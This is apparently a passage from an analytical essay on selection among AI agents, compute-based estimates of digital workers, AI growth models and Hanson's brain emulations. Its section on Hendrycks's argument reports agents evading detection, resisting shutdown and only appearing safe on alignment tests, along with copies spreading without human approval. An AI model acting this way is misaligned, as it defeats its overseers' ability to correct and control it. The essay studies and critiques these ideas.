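Accuracy fell sharply in the second market, although nobody had penalised accurate answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, and token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Selecting for short answers therefore also reduced accuracy. By the end, prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and did not know the payment rules.

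A forecaster could have predicted the fall in token use from the payment rules alone, but predicting the fall in accuracy also required knowing the correlation between the traits. Selection was probably still changing the population when the experiment stopped, because an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer and the average agent was still losing 60 units a round.

In the third condition, the researchers replaced two random agents per round, so no prompt had an advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this could be chance, but rewording may also tend to make prompts more thorough. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the copying method rather than selection.

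### Why individuals and groups can favour opposite traits

In a *public goods game*, each member of a group either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double in value, and all members share the result equally. Each member ends with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. But a free-rider, who keeps its unit and still receives a share, always earns one unit more than the contributors in the same group. Selection within a group therefore favours free-riders, but groups of contributors do better when selection acts between groups.

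The outcome depends on who meets whom. Let r be the share of contributors among a contributor's partners minus the share among a free-rider's partners. In a group of n agents, contributors earn more on average if

(2/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r] > 1.

This requires r to be above 0.33 in groups of four and above 0.49 in groups of 64. In randomly formed groups r is about zero, so free-riders win unless agents play repeatedly and respond to what others did.

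*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether reputation could solve this problem. Twelve agents took turns giving resources to random partners, who received twice the amount given. Donors could see how their partner had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

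Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined in all five with GPT-4o. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two with 44% and 47%. This suggests a tipping point, though five runs are too few to establish one. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that Claude simply tended to make strategies more generous when rewriting them. A condition that replaced agents at random would have helped to test this. Both models are now obsolete, so the study is better evidence that models differ than of how any current model behaves.

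### An experiment with hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much larger groups. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a "Collective" attitude, which put the group first, or a "Selfish" one. Each model then turned its strategies into code, so the games could run without querying the models again. For each of three games, the researchers collected 512 strategies per model and attitude.

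The agents played three games. The first was the public goods game. In the second, the *collective-risk game*, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third, agents harvest a shared resource that can run out. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation they played at least four games in random groups, and each then compared its payoff with that of one random user. The probability of copying that user's model and attitude was

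1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus one's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. When payoffs are equal, the probability is 50%, and a gap of 0.1 raises it only to 52.5%. For small gaps, this rule gives the replicator equation with a fitness difference of d/2, so a gap of 0.02 corresponds to the 1% advantage in the earlier example. Rare random changes kept any type from disappearing for good. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

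| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selection also changed which models people used. In groups of 64, Selfish GPT users made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up using Gemini, split about evenly between the two attitudes.

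Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups protects cooperation when groups are small, because some groups then consist entirely of Collective agents by chance. If half the users are Collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64. However, the results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out such luck. Perhaps repeated play matters more, because in a group of four each agent's choice is a third of what each of the others sees, so free-riding is more likely to make them stop contributing.

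*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) summarises an experiment that gives more direct evidence of the effect of selection between groups. Prompts evolved under selection between individuals ended in defection, but those evolved under selection between groups stayed cooperative. An operator who replaces whole teams based on team results may therefore get different agents from one who replaces the lowest-scoring individuals.

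The February 2026 version of the study by Willis and colleagues also reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first, but the May version does not repeat this comparison. The simulated users cared only about payoffs, could switch at no cost, and had no way to build reputations or agree on rules. The results therefore indicate the outcome that imitation alone would lead to, but not how fast a real population would reach it.

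### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to the long run. An AI system is "selfish" in this argument if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The argument has six steps:

1. *Variation.* There will be many AI agents, and they will differ because users and companies adapt them to different purposes.
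2. *Retention.* New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers build on existing systems and imitate successful ones.
3. *Differences in fitness.* Some agents will spread more than others. Together with the first two conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, this is enough for natural selection.
4. *Competition.* Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI and check them less will beat more cautious rivals. Selection will then shape AI more than its designers' intentions do.
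5. *Selfish traits spread.* An agent that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. An agent that is hard to switch off, gains resources or merely appears useful also tends to last longer.
6. *Nature's safeguards fail.* Animals help relatives, partners who can repay them and members of their group. Advanced AI systems would not be related to humans, would gain little from their help and could do better in groups without them.

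Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute because they already describe commercial software. The conclusion depends mainly on steps four and five.

The experiment by Willis and colleagues supports these steps less than it might seem to, because its Selfish agents exploited other agents on behalf of their users, whereas Hendrycks is concerned with agents that spread at the expense of humans. A population could become selfish in Willis and colleagues' sense while every agent still obeyed its user.

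### The reply that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so selection has made many breeds gentle and obedient. They argue that the traits selection produces depend on who controls reproduction. Animals that survive and breed without human help tend to evolve selfish traits, while domesticated animals evolve the traits their breeders choose. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to continue, and they have reasons to reject disobedient ones.

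Competition need not change this. Flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators punished airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has more uses and people understand its workings less well. They accept that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems which copied themselves without human control, or "went feral", could become dangerously selfish.

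An intelligent system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair reply about the origin of selfishness, but if selfishness arose in some other way, such as through training, hiding it could still help it spread.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour, which did not affect the breeders' control over them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might affect developers' control over it. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program cannot act outside the game. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that uncertainty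 is no reason to delay precautions. This is an argument about policy and does not make their forecast more likely.

The arithmetic experiment suggests that selection can be dangerous even when it isn't wild. Domestication protects people only if selectors reward what they actually want. The experiment's designers controlled all the copying, as breeders do, but they rewarded only brevity and got agents that were nearly always wrong.

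### What would decide between them

The disagreement is partly about quantities that researchers could measure:

- *Copies made without human approval.* If agents increasingly start and maintain copies that nobody authorised, domestication is ending. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for this kind of change.
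- *The fitness of unwanted traits.* Hendrycks's argument implies that agents which resist shutdown or deceive their users will leave more copies than similar agents which do not. Boudry and Friederich's implies that they will leave fewer. This is the covariance between a trait and fitness, and researchers could estimate it by following many versions of agents over time.
- *Behaviour outside tests.* Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication works. But scores would also improve if selection favoured agents that only appear safe. If behaviour in unannounced checks during ordinary use improves as well, Boudry's interpretation becomes more likely.
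- *The commercial cost of restraint.* Airlines lost customers after crashes, but a customer may gain from an agent that cheats somebody else. If agents that refuse to do so lose users to agents that comply, market competition is selecting against restraint, even though people still control all the copying.

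## Estimating the number of digital workers and the growth of their economy

Computing power limits how many agents there can be. Forecasters can estimate this limit for agents that do not exist yet, because it depends on chips, and they can track chip sales and performance.

### Dividing computing power by what one agent needs

The number of agents that can run at the same time is

N = C × u / c,

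where C is the total computing power in operations per second, u is the share of it that chips achieve in practice, and c is the power one agent needs. A language model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, one agent needs 10¹³ operations per second. If C is 10²² and u is 30%, there is room for 10²² × 0.3 / 10¹³ = 300 million agents.

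The world already has more computing power than this. The research organisation Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably running. Those 16 million give a C of about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second.

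The other inputs are less certain. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) assumed that u was between 5% and 30%, and estimated that GPT-5 needed 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, these ranges give between about 50 million and 1.9 billion agents. Even the lower figure depends on every chip running agents, but many are used to train new models or to select the posts and adverts people see. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power to run models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

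Memory can be a tighter limit than operations. To write each token, a chip has to reread the model's weights and a stored record of the text the agent is working with. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips could run the open model Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

| Text the agent reads per request | Tokens written per second, all chips | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
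|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 million |

An agent that works with long documents can therefore take up as much hardware as 40 agents that answer short questions.

These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the number of operations the world's AI chips could perform grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents with very long texts grew 4.6-fold, mostly because of Blackwell chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on these estimates, real throughput in one test was only about half the calculated value, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

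Better software also reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* that efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold per year. Together with 2.6-fold growth in hardware, this would multiply the possible number of agents of fixed ability by 8 to 26 each year. The number of agents running the newest models could grow much more slowly, because those models may need more computing power.

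Forecasters also need to check what a published trend measures. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues expect the number of AI chips to double every nine months, from 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a trend in the computing power added each quarter. Since each new chip is more powerful than the last, the number of chips grows more slowly.

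### Why the number of agents is ambiguous

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Fifty million copies at human speed could do the same amount of thinking. A forecaster could reasonably report either number, but the two populations would behave differently. The fast copies could finish a long chain of dependent steps 50 times sooner, while the slow ones could hold 50 times as many separate conversations.

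Copies also start and stop. If 300 million agents are running at any moment and each is deleted and replaced after five minutes, more than 86 billion agents will run in a day. An operator can also save an agent and restart it months later, and until then it needs storage but no computation. A useful estimate therefore gives the number of agents running at once, their speed and how long they typically run.

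For economic forecasts, the amount of work matters more than the number of copies. A *digital worker* is the amount of AI activity that does as much work as one full-time person. Denain and colleagues estimated how many OpenAI could run with GPT-5, which they thought was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. They compared this with human work in two ways:

- *By thinking speed.* People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This gives about 80 million digital workers.
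- *By completed tasks.* GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. This gives between 2.4 and 24 million.

Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another common method divides computing power by the 10¹⁵ operations per second that a human brain may perform, and gives only about 100,000. These figures all cover only tasks GPT-5 could already do, so none of them means it could have replaced that many people. The amount of computing per worker also varies with the task, and GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, accounts for this.

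### How copyable labour changes growth

Long-run forecasts of computing power depend on the economy that pays for it. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. For the leading developers to keep quadrupling their computing power each year in the long run, that spending would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

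Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A Kᵃ L¹⁻ᵃ,

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is often about one third. Doubling capital without adding workers then raises output by only 26%, because each worker has more machines but no more time.

If people invest a share s of output Y, and a share d of capital K wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sY/K − d. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls when capital grows faster than labour, so growth slows. In the long run, only better technology and a larger workforce can sustain growth.

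Now suppose that p units of output buy one digital worker, which can do everything a person can. Investors will divide their total wealth, W, so that digital workers and ordinary capital are equally profitable. This puts a share a of wealth into capital and 1 − a into workers. Leaving out human labour, which becomes relatively small, and assuming that both kinds of investment wear out at the same rate, output is

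Y = BW, where B = A aᵃ [(1 − a)/p]¹⁻ᵃ.

Wealth now grows at the rate sB − d, which does not fall as wealth increases. For example, with B = 0.5, s = 30% and d = 10%, the economy grows by 5% a year indefinitely. If the price of a digital worker halves, B rises by 59% and growth increases to about 14% a year. A second halving raises it to about 28%. Copyable labour therefore stops growth from slowing, but very fast growth also requires cheap digital workers.

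### The limit on wages

An employer who can get the same work from a machine will not pay a person more than the machine costs. If computing power costs r per hour and a machine needs q hours of computing to do an hour of a person's work, the person's hourly wage cannot exceed r × q. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Milkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an expert who could do only those tasks would earn at most $1.50 an hour.

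The limit applies only to perfect substitutes. A programmer may earn more than before if an AI tool writes code but cannot work out what a customer needs. The limit can also rise, because r depends on demand. The price of an hour on AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, when developers were competing for a limited supply. But if anybody can make more digital workers, competition tends to push those workers' pay down to the cost of running them, and this has social consequences well beyond wages.

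### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson combined these ideas in a model long before language models existed. Hanson (1998) announced a first version, and the full paper is *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It shows that machines can raise wages at one time, as they mostly have so far, and later make human labour worthless in the same economy, as many people have predicted.

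The model has many jobs, and doing one job better makes the others more valuable. A computer that handles a firm's accounts *complements* the sales staff, whose work is worth more when the accounts are in order, but it *replaces* the accountant. Computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over them. As computers become cheaper, they take over jobs where that advantage is larger.

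If computers do a share b of all jobs, the human wage is proportional to

(1 − b) × Y/H,

where H is the number of people, so Y/H is output per person. Early on, wages rise because output grows faster than the share of human jobs shrinks. For instance, if output per person doubles while people go from doing 90% of jobs to 80%, wages rise by 78%. Later, the same increase in output may come with a fall from 20% of jobs to 5%, and wages then halve.

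Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. This assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. By the wage formula, pay would fall by about a quarter over those years, although output per person would more than double.

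To calculate growth, Hanson uses a simpler version in which machines suddenly become able to do any job:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ, with L = H + U.

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and U is the number of machine intelligences, which can replace people. Here β is an exponent, not the majority force. U is zero while computers are expensive. Once a machine intelligence earns enough to cover its cost, investors build more, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

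Let g_A and g_H be the growth rates of technology and the human population, and let f be the rate at which computer prices fall. Output grows at the rate

- (g_A + αg_H + γf)/(1 − β − γ) before machine intelligence, and
- [g_A + (α + γ)f]/(1 − β − α − γ) afterwards.

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year and the population growing by 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, so f is about 35%. Growth rises from 4.3% a year before the change to 45% after it, enough to double output every 18 months. Falling computer prices then make labour cheaper as well as ordinary computers, which raises the numerator about fivefold. The economy can also turn output into more labour, which roughly halves the denominator.

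The number of machine intelligences grows even faster than output and doubles about every ten months, so each one has less and less to consume. People could still become much richer if they kept a fixed share of all capital, but they would live on investments rather than wages.

Wages also recover if customers want some services only from people. If such services remain 5% of output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages drop to a fifth of what they would otherwise be at the same output, but then rise with the economy and make up the loss in about six years.

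Hanson calls the estimates conservative because they assume technology improves at a fixed rate. When Hanson lets it improve with production experience, even a slight fall in labour's exponent, from 0.25 to 0.24, makes growth accelerate without limit. But other assumptions speed up growth, namely that capital never wears out and that factories and power stations can be built without delay. Computing prices have also fallen more slowly than Hanson assumed. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which reduces the 45% estimate to about 37%.

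To support such high growth rates, the paper cites an extrapolation of historical growth trends, whose median prediction was that the economy would start to double every one to two years around 2025. That did not happen, though Hanson had warned of large uncertainty. This is evidence against the extrapolation but not against the model, which describes an economy where machines can do almost any job and includes no date for when this will happen.

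### Whether wages have to collapse

Not all later models predict that wages will fall. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews this research and notes that Korinek and Suh (2024) describe scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any kind of valuable work.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion than Hanson. Restrepo calls work *bottleneck* if growth eventually stalls without it, and *supplementary* otherwise. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows in proportion to computing power, and wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work.

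For example, suppose reproducing everything people do takes one unit of computing power, and the economy has 99 units in addition to its people. People then receive 1% of income. If computing power grows a hundredfold, their share falls to about 0.01%, but their pay stays the same because each unit still produces as much as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also reports that, in Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI.

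In Hanson's model, ordinary capital and other inputs do not keep pace with the number of machine workers, so each additional worker adds less output than the last and wages fall. In Restrepo's model, computing power can supply everything that growth requires, so its value per unit does not fall. The forecast for wages therefore depends on whether the trillionth agent would add as much output as the billionth. If land, energy or raw materials run short, Hanson's assumption seems more realistic.

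### The bottleneck objection

Both models let output grow very large once machines can do enough of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, warn that growth may instead depend on the tasks that remain hard to automate. Suppose a product needs two tasks, with x units of the automated one and h units of the human one, and output is

Y = 2/(1/x + 1/h).

Jones calls such tasks *weak links* because plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. The table compares this equation with Y = √(xh), which treats the tasks in the same way as Hanson's model.

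| Automated task (x) | Human task (h) | Output with weak links | Output with Hanson's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With weak links, even unlimited automation of a task that starts with half of income can only double output. If the task started with 2% of income, which is software's share in the United States, unlimited automation would raise output by only about 2%. People who do the human task benefit, because their share of income rises from 50% to 99.9% in the fourth row.

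Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model with many such tasks to American data. They found that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary of their work by Markus' Academy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

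Estimates of the delay differ. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which AI raised output by just 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, replies that growth will be at least 30% by then, because automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. The disagreement is mainly about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the growth equations cannot settle.

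Restrepo replies that no bottleneck is permanent if AI can do every kind of work. In the last row of the table, output jumps from 2 to 1,000 when machines take over the second task. Critics respond that people may still be needed for some tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work could remain a bottleneck, since some skills that people find easy, such as handling objects, are very hard for machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds that people may have to check what agents produce, because unchecked work can look useful while doing harm.

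These objections are strongest over the next few years, while robots are still limited and people do much of the checking. They would rule out explosive growth permanently only if there were some essential task that machines could never do at an affordable cost, which is much harder to defend.

Income data can help show whether weak links are holding growth back. If they are, the share of income going to automated tasks should shrink as those tasks become cheaper, while the share going to the remaining human tasks rises. But high pay for human work is not evidence that the work will stay human. In the two-task example, people's share of income is highest just before machines can do the second task.

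## Working out a whole society from economics: Hanson's brain emulations

Growth equations can suggest how many digital workers an economy might contain and how little they might earn, but not who those workers would be or how they would live. Robin Hanson, whose growth model has machines replacing human labour, has made the most detailed attempt to answer these questions. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy human minds into computers before they could design a human-level AI. *The Age of Em* (2016) extends his answer to a whole society of these copies, including its cities, politics, marriages and swear words.

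An *em* is a brain emulation. To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a computer model that processes signals as the brain does. As Hanson explained to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, this is like moving an old program to a new computer. The engineers have to imitate the old machine but don't need to understand the program.

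### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Hanson assumes that brain emulations (ems) become cheap and that human nature stays the same. He then applies results that most specialists already accept, mainly from economics but also from physics, psychology and other fields. When nobody fully understands why people do something, such as swearing, he assumes that ems will do it too.

To get concrete results, Hanson also makes simplifying assumptions, and compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. He assumes that the brain is too complex for engineers to redesign, so they can copy an em, stop it or change its speed, but can make only small changes to its mind. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. The book mostly describes em society once it has settled down, because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than a transition.

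Hanson's scenario depends on certain conditions, and light regulation is one of the most important. He defends this assumption by arguing that a worldwide limit on copying would need strict surveillance, and that a ban in some countries would only delay ems until another country made them.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example from 1994 is a contract lawyer who has become an em. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and somebody offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its hardware. She will agree if the copy could repay the loan from its wages and still find life worth living. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, but each one adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until no capable em would agree to another copy.

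Wages can fall close to the cost of hardware even if most ems refuse to work for so little. Suppose hardware costs $11 a day and most em lawyers want at least $50, but one will work for $12. That em's copies can take all the work, so the wage falls to about $12 and nearly all lawyers are copies of one person. If several ems will work for that little, the argument also requires that they cannot agree to limit their numbers.

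In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have become competing ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds. Ems would be poor, but they would live in comfortable virtual worlds and never go hungry. Because copyable labour limits wages, ordinary people could no longer earn much from work and would live on their investments.

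### A few originals and their clans

An employer that can copy the best programmer a million times has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, each as exceptional as a billionaire or an Olympic gold medallist. The exact number is uncertain, and Hanson also considers a world in which many more people are copied.

Selection would act on attitudes as well as talent. Investors would lend to ems that seem likely to repay, which would favour those who work hard, value life even when it is difficult and do not mind if some of their copies end. The replicator equation describes this kind of selection, but here it could act very quickly, because a copy starts with all of its parent's values.

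To predict other traits, Hanson looks at what correlates with high productivity in workers today and concludes that ems will tend to be married, religious, conscientious and early risers. This step seems weaker, because a trait that is common among good workers need not be common among the best 1,000 in the world.

All the copies of one person form a *clan*. Its members would know one another's habits from their own experience, so Hanson expects them to trust one another more than relatives do. A clan could borrow money, negotiate wages and accept legal liability for its members. One dishonest copy would damage the reputation of all the others, so the clan would have good reason to supervise its members. It could also tell a member how similar copies had fared in the same kind of job or marriage.

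### Why most ems think a thousand times faster than people

An em with more hardware can think faster. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, at speeds from a million times slower than a person to a million times faster. Managers would run fast so that they could coordinate more workers, and retired ems would run slowly to save money.

The typical speed, about 1,000 times human speed, is a compromise between keeping up with the economy and staying in touch with other ems. Hanson predicts that the economy will double every month. An em at the typical speed can fit a career that feels like 100 years into about five weeks, during which the economy doubles only once, so it can keep the same profession. An em at human speed would see the economy double 12 times in a year of work and would have to retrain constantly.

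Much faster ems would have trouble meeting. A signal takes at least 0.1 milliseconds to travel 15 km and back. At 1,000 times human speed, that would feel like a tenth of a second, which would hardly disturb a conversation. At a million times human speed, it would feel like 100 seconds.

### Copies made for a single task

At any moment, most ems would be *spurs*, copies that do one task, often lasting about an hour, and then end or retire to a very slow speed. An em that works 12 hours a day also has to pay for hardware during the other 12. A spur starts rested and stops before it needs to sleep, so it has no time off to pay for. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. However, the original learns nothing from a spur's work.

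Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon, not as dying, because the original lives on. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts this, since each spur would be fully aware and have its own identity, but admits that spurs would have little time or computing power to plan an escape. Selection supports Hanson's view, because ems that hated the idea would make few spurs. This support is weakest at the beginning, when ems would still have ordinary people's attitudes, and Hanson's equilibrium analysis doesn't cover that period.

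### Dense cities and an economy that doubles every month

Traffic congestion limits the size of cities today. Ems could meet in virtual reality without travelling, so Hanson expects most of them to live in a few huge cities, where they would be close enough to each other to avoid signal delays. Pipes, mostly for cooling, would fill about half of each city's volume.

Hanson gives two arguments for monthly doubling. The first is that a factory today takes roughly one to three months to make machines similar in quantity and value to those it contains. An em economy could keep up this rate because, as in Hanson's growth model, it could manufacture workers too.

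The other argument comes from history. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth became 250 times faster with farming and 67 times faster with industry. Another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of 3 to 12 weeks. Each era lasted seven to ten doublings, so the em era might last only a year or two, which would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em.

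The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, considers this the craziest claim in the book. In a review for Econlib (2016), he argues that planning rules, scarce resources or any essential task that ems did badly could hold the economy back. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry began.

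The two earlier accelerations are a fair answer to the claim that such growth is impossible, but they are too few to establish a pattern. The factory estimate also leaves out the time it takes to open mines and build power stations. Monthly doubling therefore seems much less certain than the fall in wages, which requires only cheap copies and competition.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups even more closely united than Hanson's clans. A *superorganism* is a group of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. It could save an em at its most productive, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and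 delete the rest. Returning often to the same saved copy would stop the members' values from drifting apart, so they could cooperate without courts or contracts.

When wages are close to the cost of hardware, a small advantage is enough to displace everyone else. Take the lawyers who earn $12 a day and pay $11 for hardware. If the members of a superorganism each produce 20% more, they can afford up to $14.40. Once their demand raises the price of hardware above $12, the other lawyers cannot afford to run.

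Shulman also imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Self-interested ems would have strong reason to avoid such a war, but a superorganism might attack because it could use the captured resources to replace its lost members.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade can achieve most of these gains at a lower cost. For example, before copying itself, an em could agree that any copy which can no longer pay for its hardware will end. Constantly returning to one saved copy would also waste what the other copies had learned, because there may be no easy way to merge their memories. He adds that evolution and business have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and he expects em organisations to be only somewhat larger than ours.

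Since Hanson's spurs already accept their own end, the disagreement is mainly about how large a loyal group can become. Hanson's examples of failed loyalty come mostly from groups whose members differ, so they are weak evidence about identical copies. The cells of a body share their genes and cooperate in the trillions, but they do not learn separate professions. The loss of learning that Hanson describes would still limit a superorganism that needs many different skills.

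### Whether employers would choose docile ems

Caplan accepts that employers would copy only a few people, but expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who obey without complaint. In another post for Econlib, he argues that these ems would be slaves. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies to find out how much they can do, and then punish any copy that did less. Ems would then have little use for the clans, friendships and politics that Hanson describes, because they would organise themselves as their owners wished.

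Hanson answers that the most productive people today are not docile, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan responds in *The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly. A single case cannot show how much fear contributed to their success, but Caplan is right that studies of free workers are a poor guide to what motivates slaves.

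Hanson has a better argument that does not depend on psychology. If a free em works for little more than the cost of its hardware, its employer would gain almost nothing by owning it. He also points out in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so companies would have to either find volunteers who expected decent treatment or kill people against their will.

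These arguments make slavery less likely, but employers might still prefer docile ems. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan notes that docile workers are cheaper because nobody has to spend resources making them comply. Hanson replies that somewhat more obedient ems would still be recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. Employers' preference for docility may vary by job, since obedience is worth more in routine work than in research or management.

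### Whether ems would remain human

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that employers would alter ems' human minds. They could give ems the equivalent of stimulant drugs without harming a body, and reload an earlier copy if something went wrong. They could also control the part of an em's mind that produces pleasure, so that the em would want to think only about work. Alexander fears that this would lead to an economy that keeps growing although nobody in it has any purpose beyond production.

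Hanson's own premises make this objection stronger. He assumes that brains remain too complex to redesign, but Alexander points out that cheap copying would make brain research far easier. Scientists could test a change on thousands of identical copies and compare them with thousands of unchanged ones. Working at 1,000 times human speed, they could do 1,000 years of research in one calendar year.

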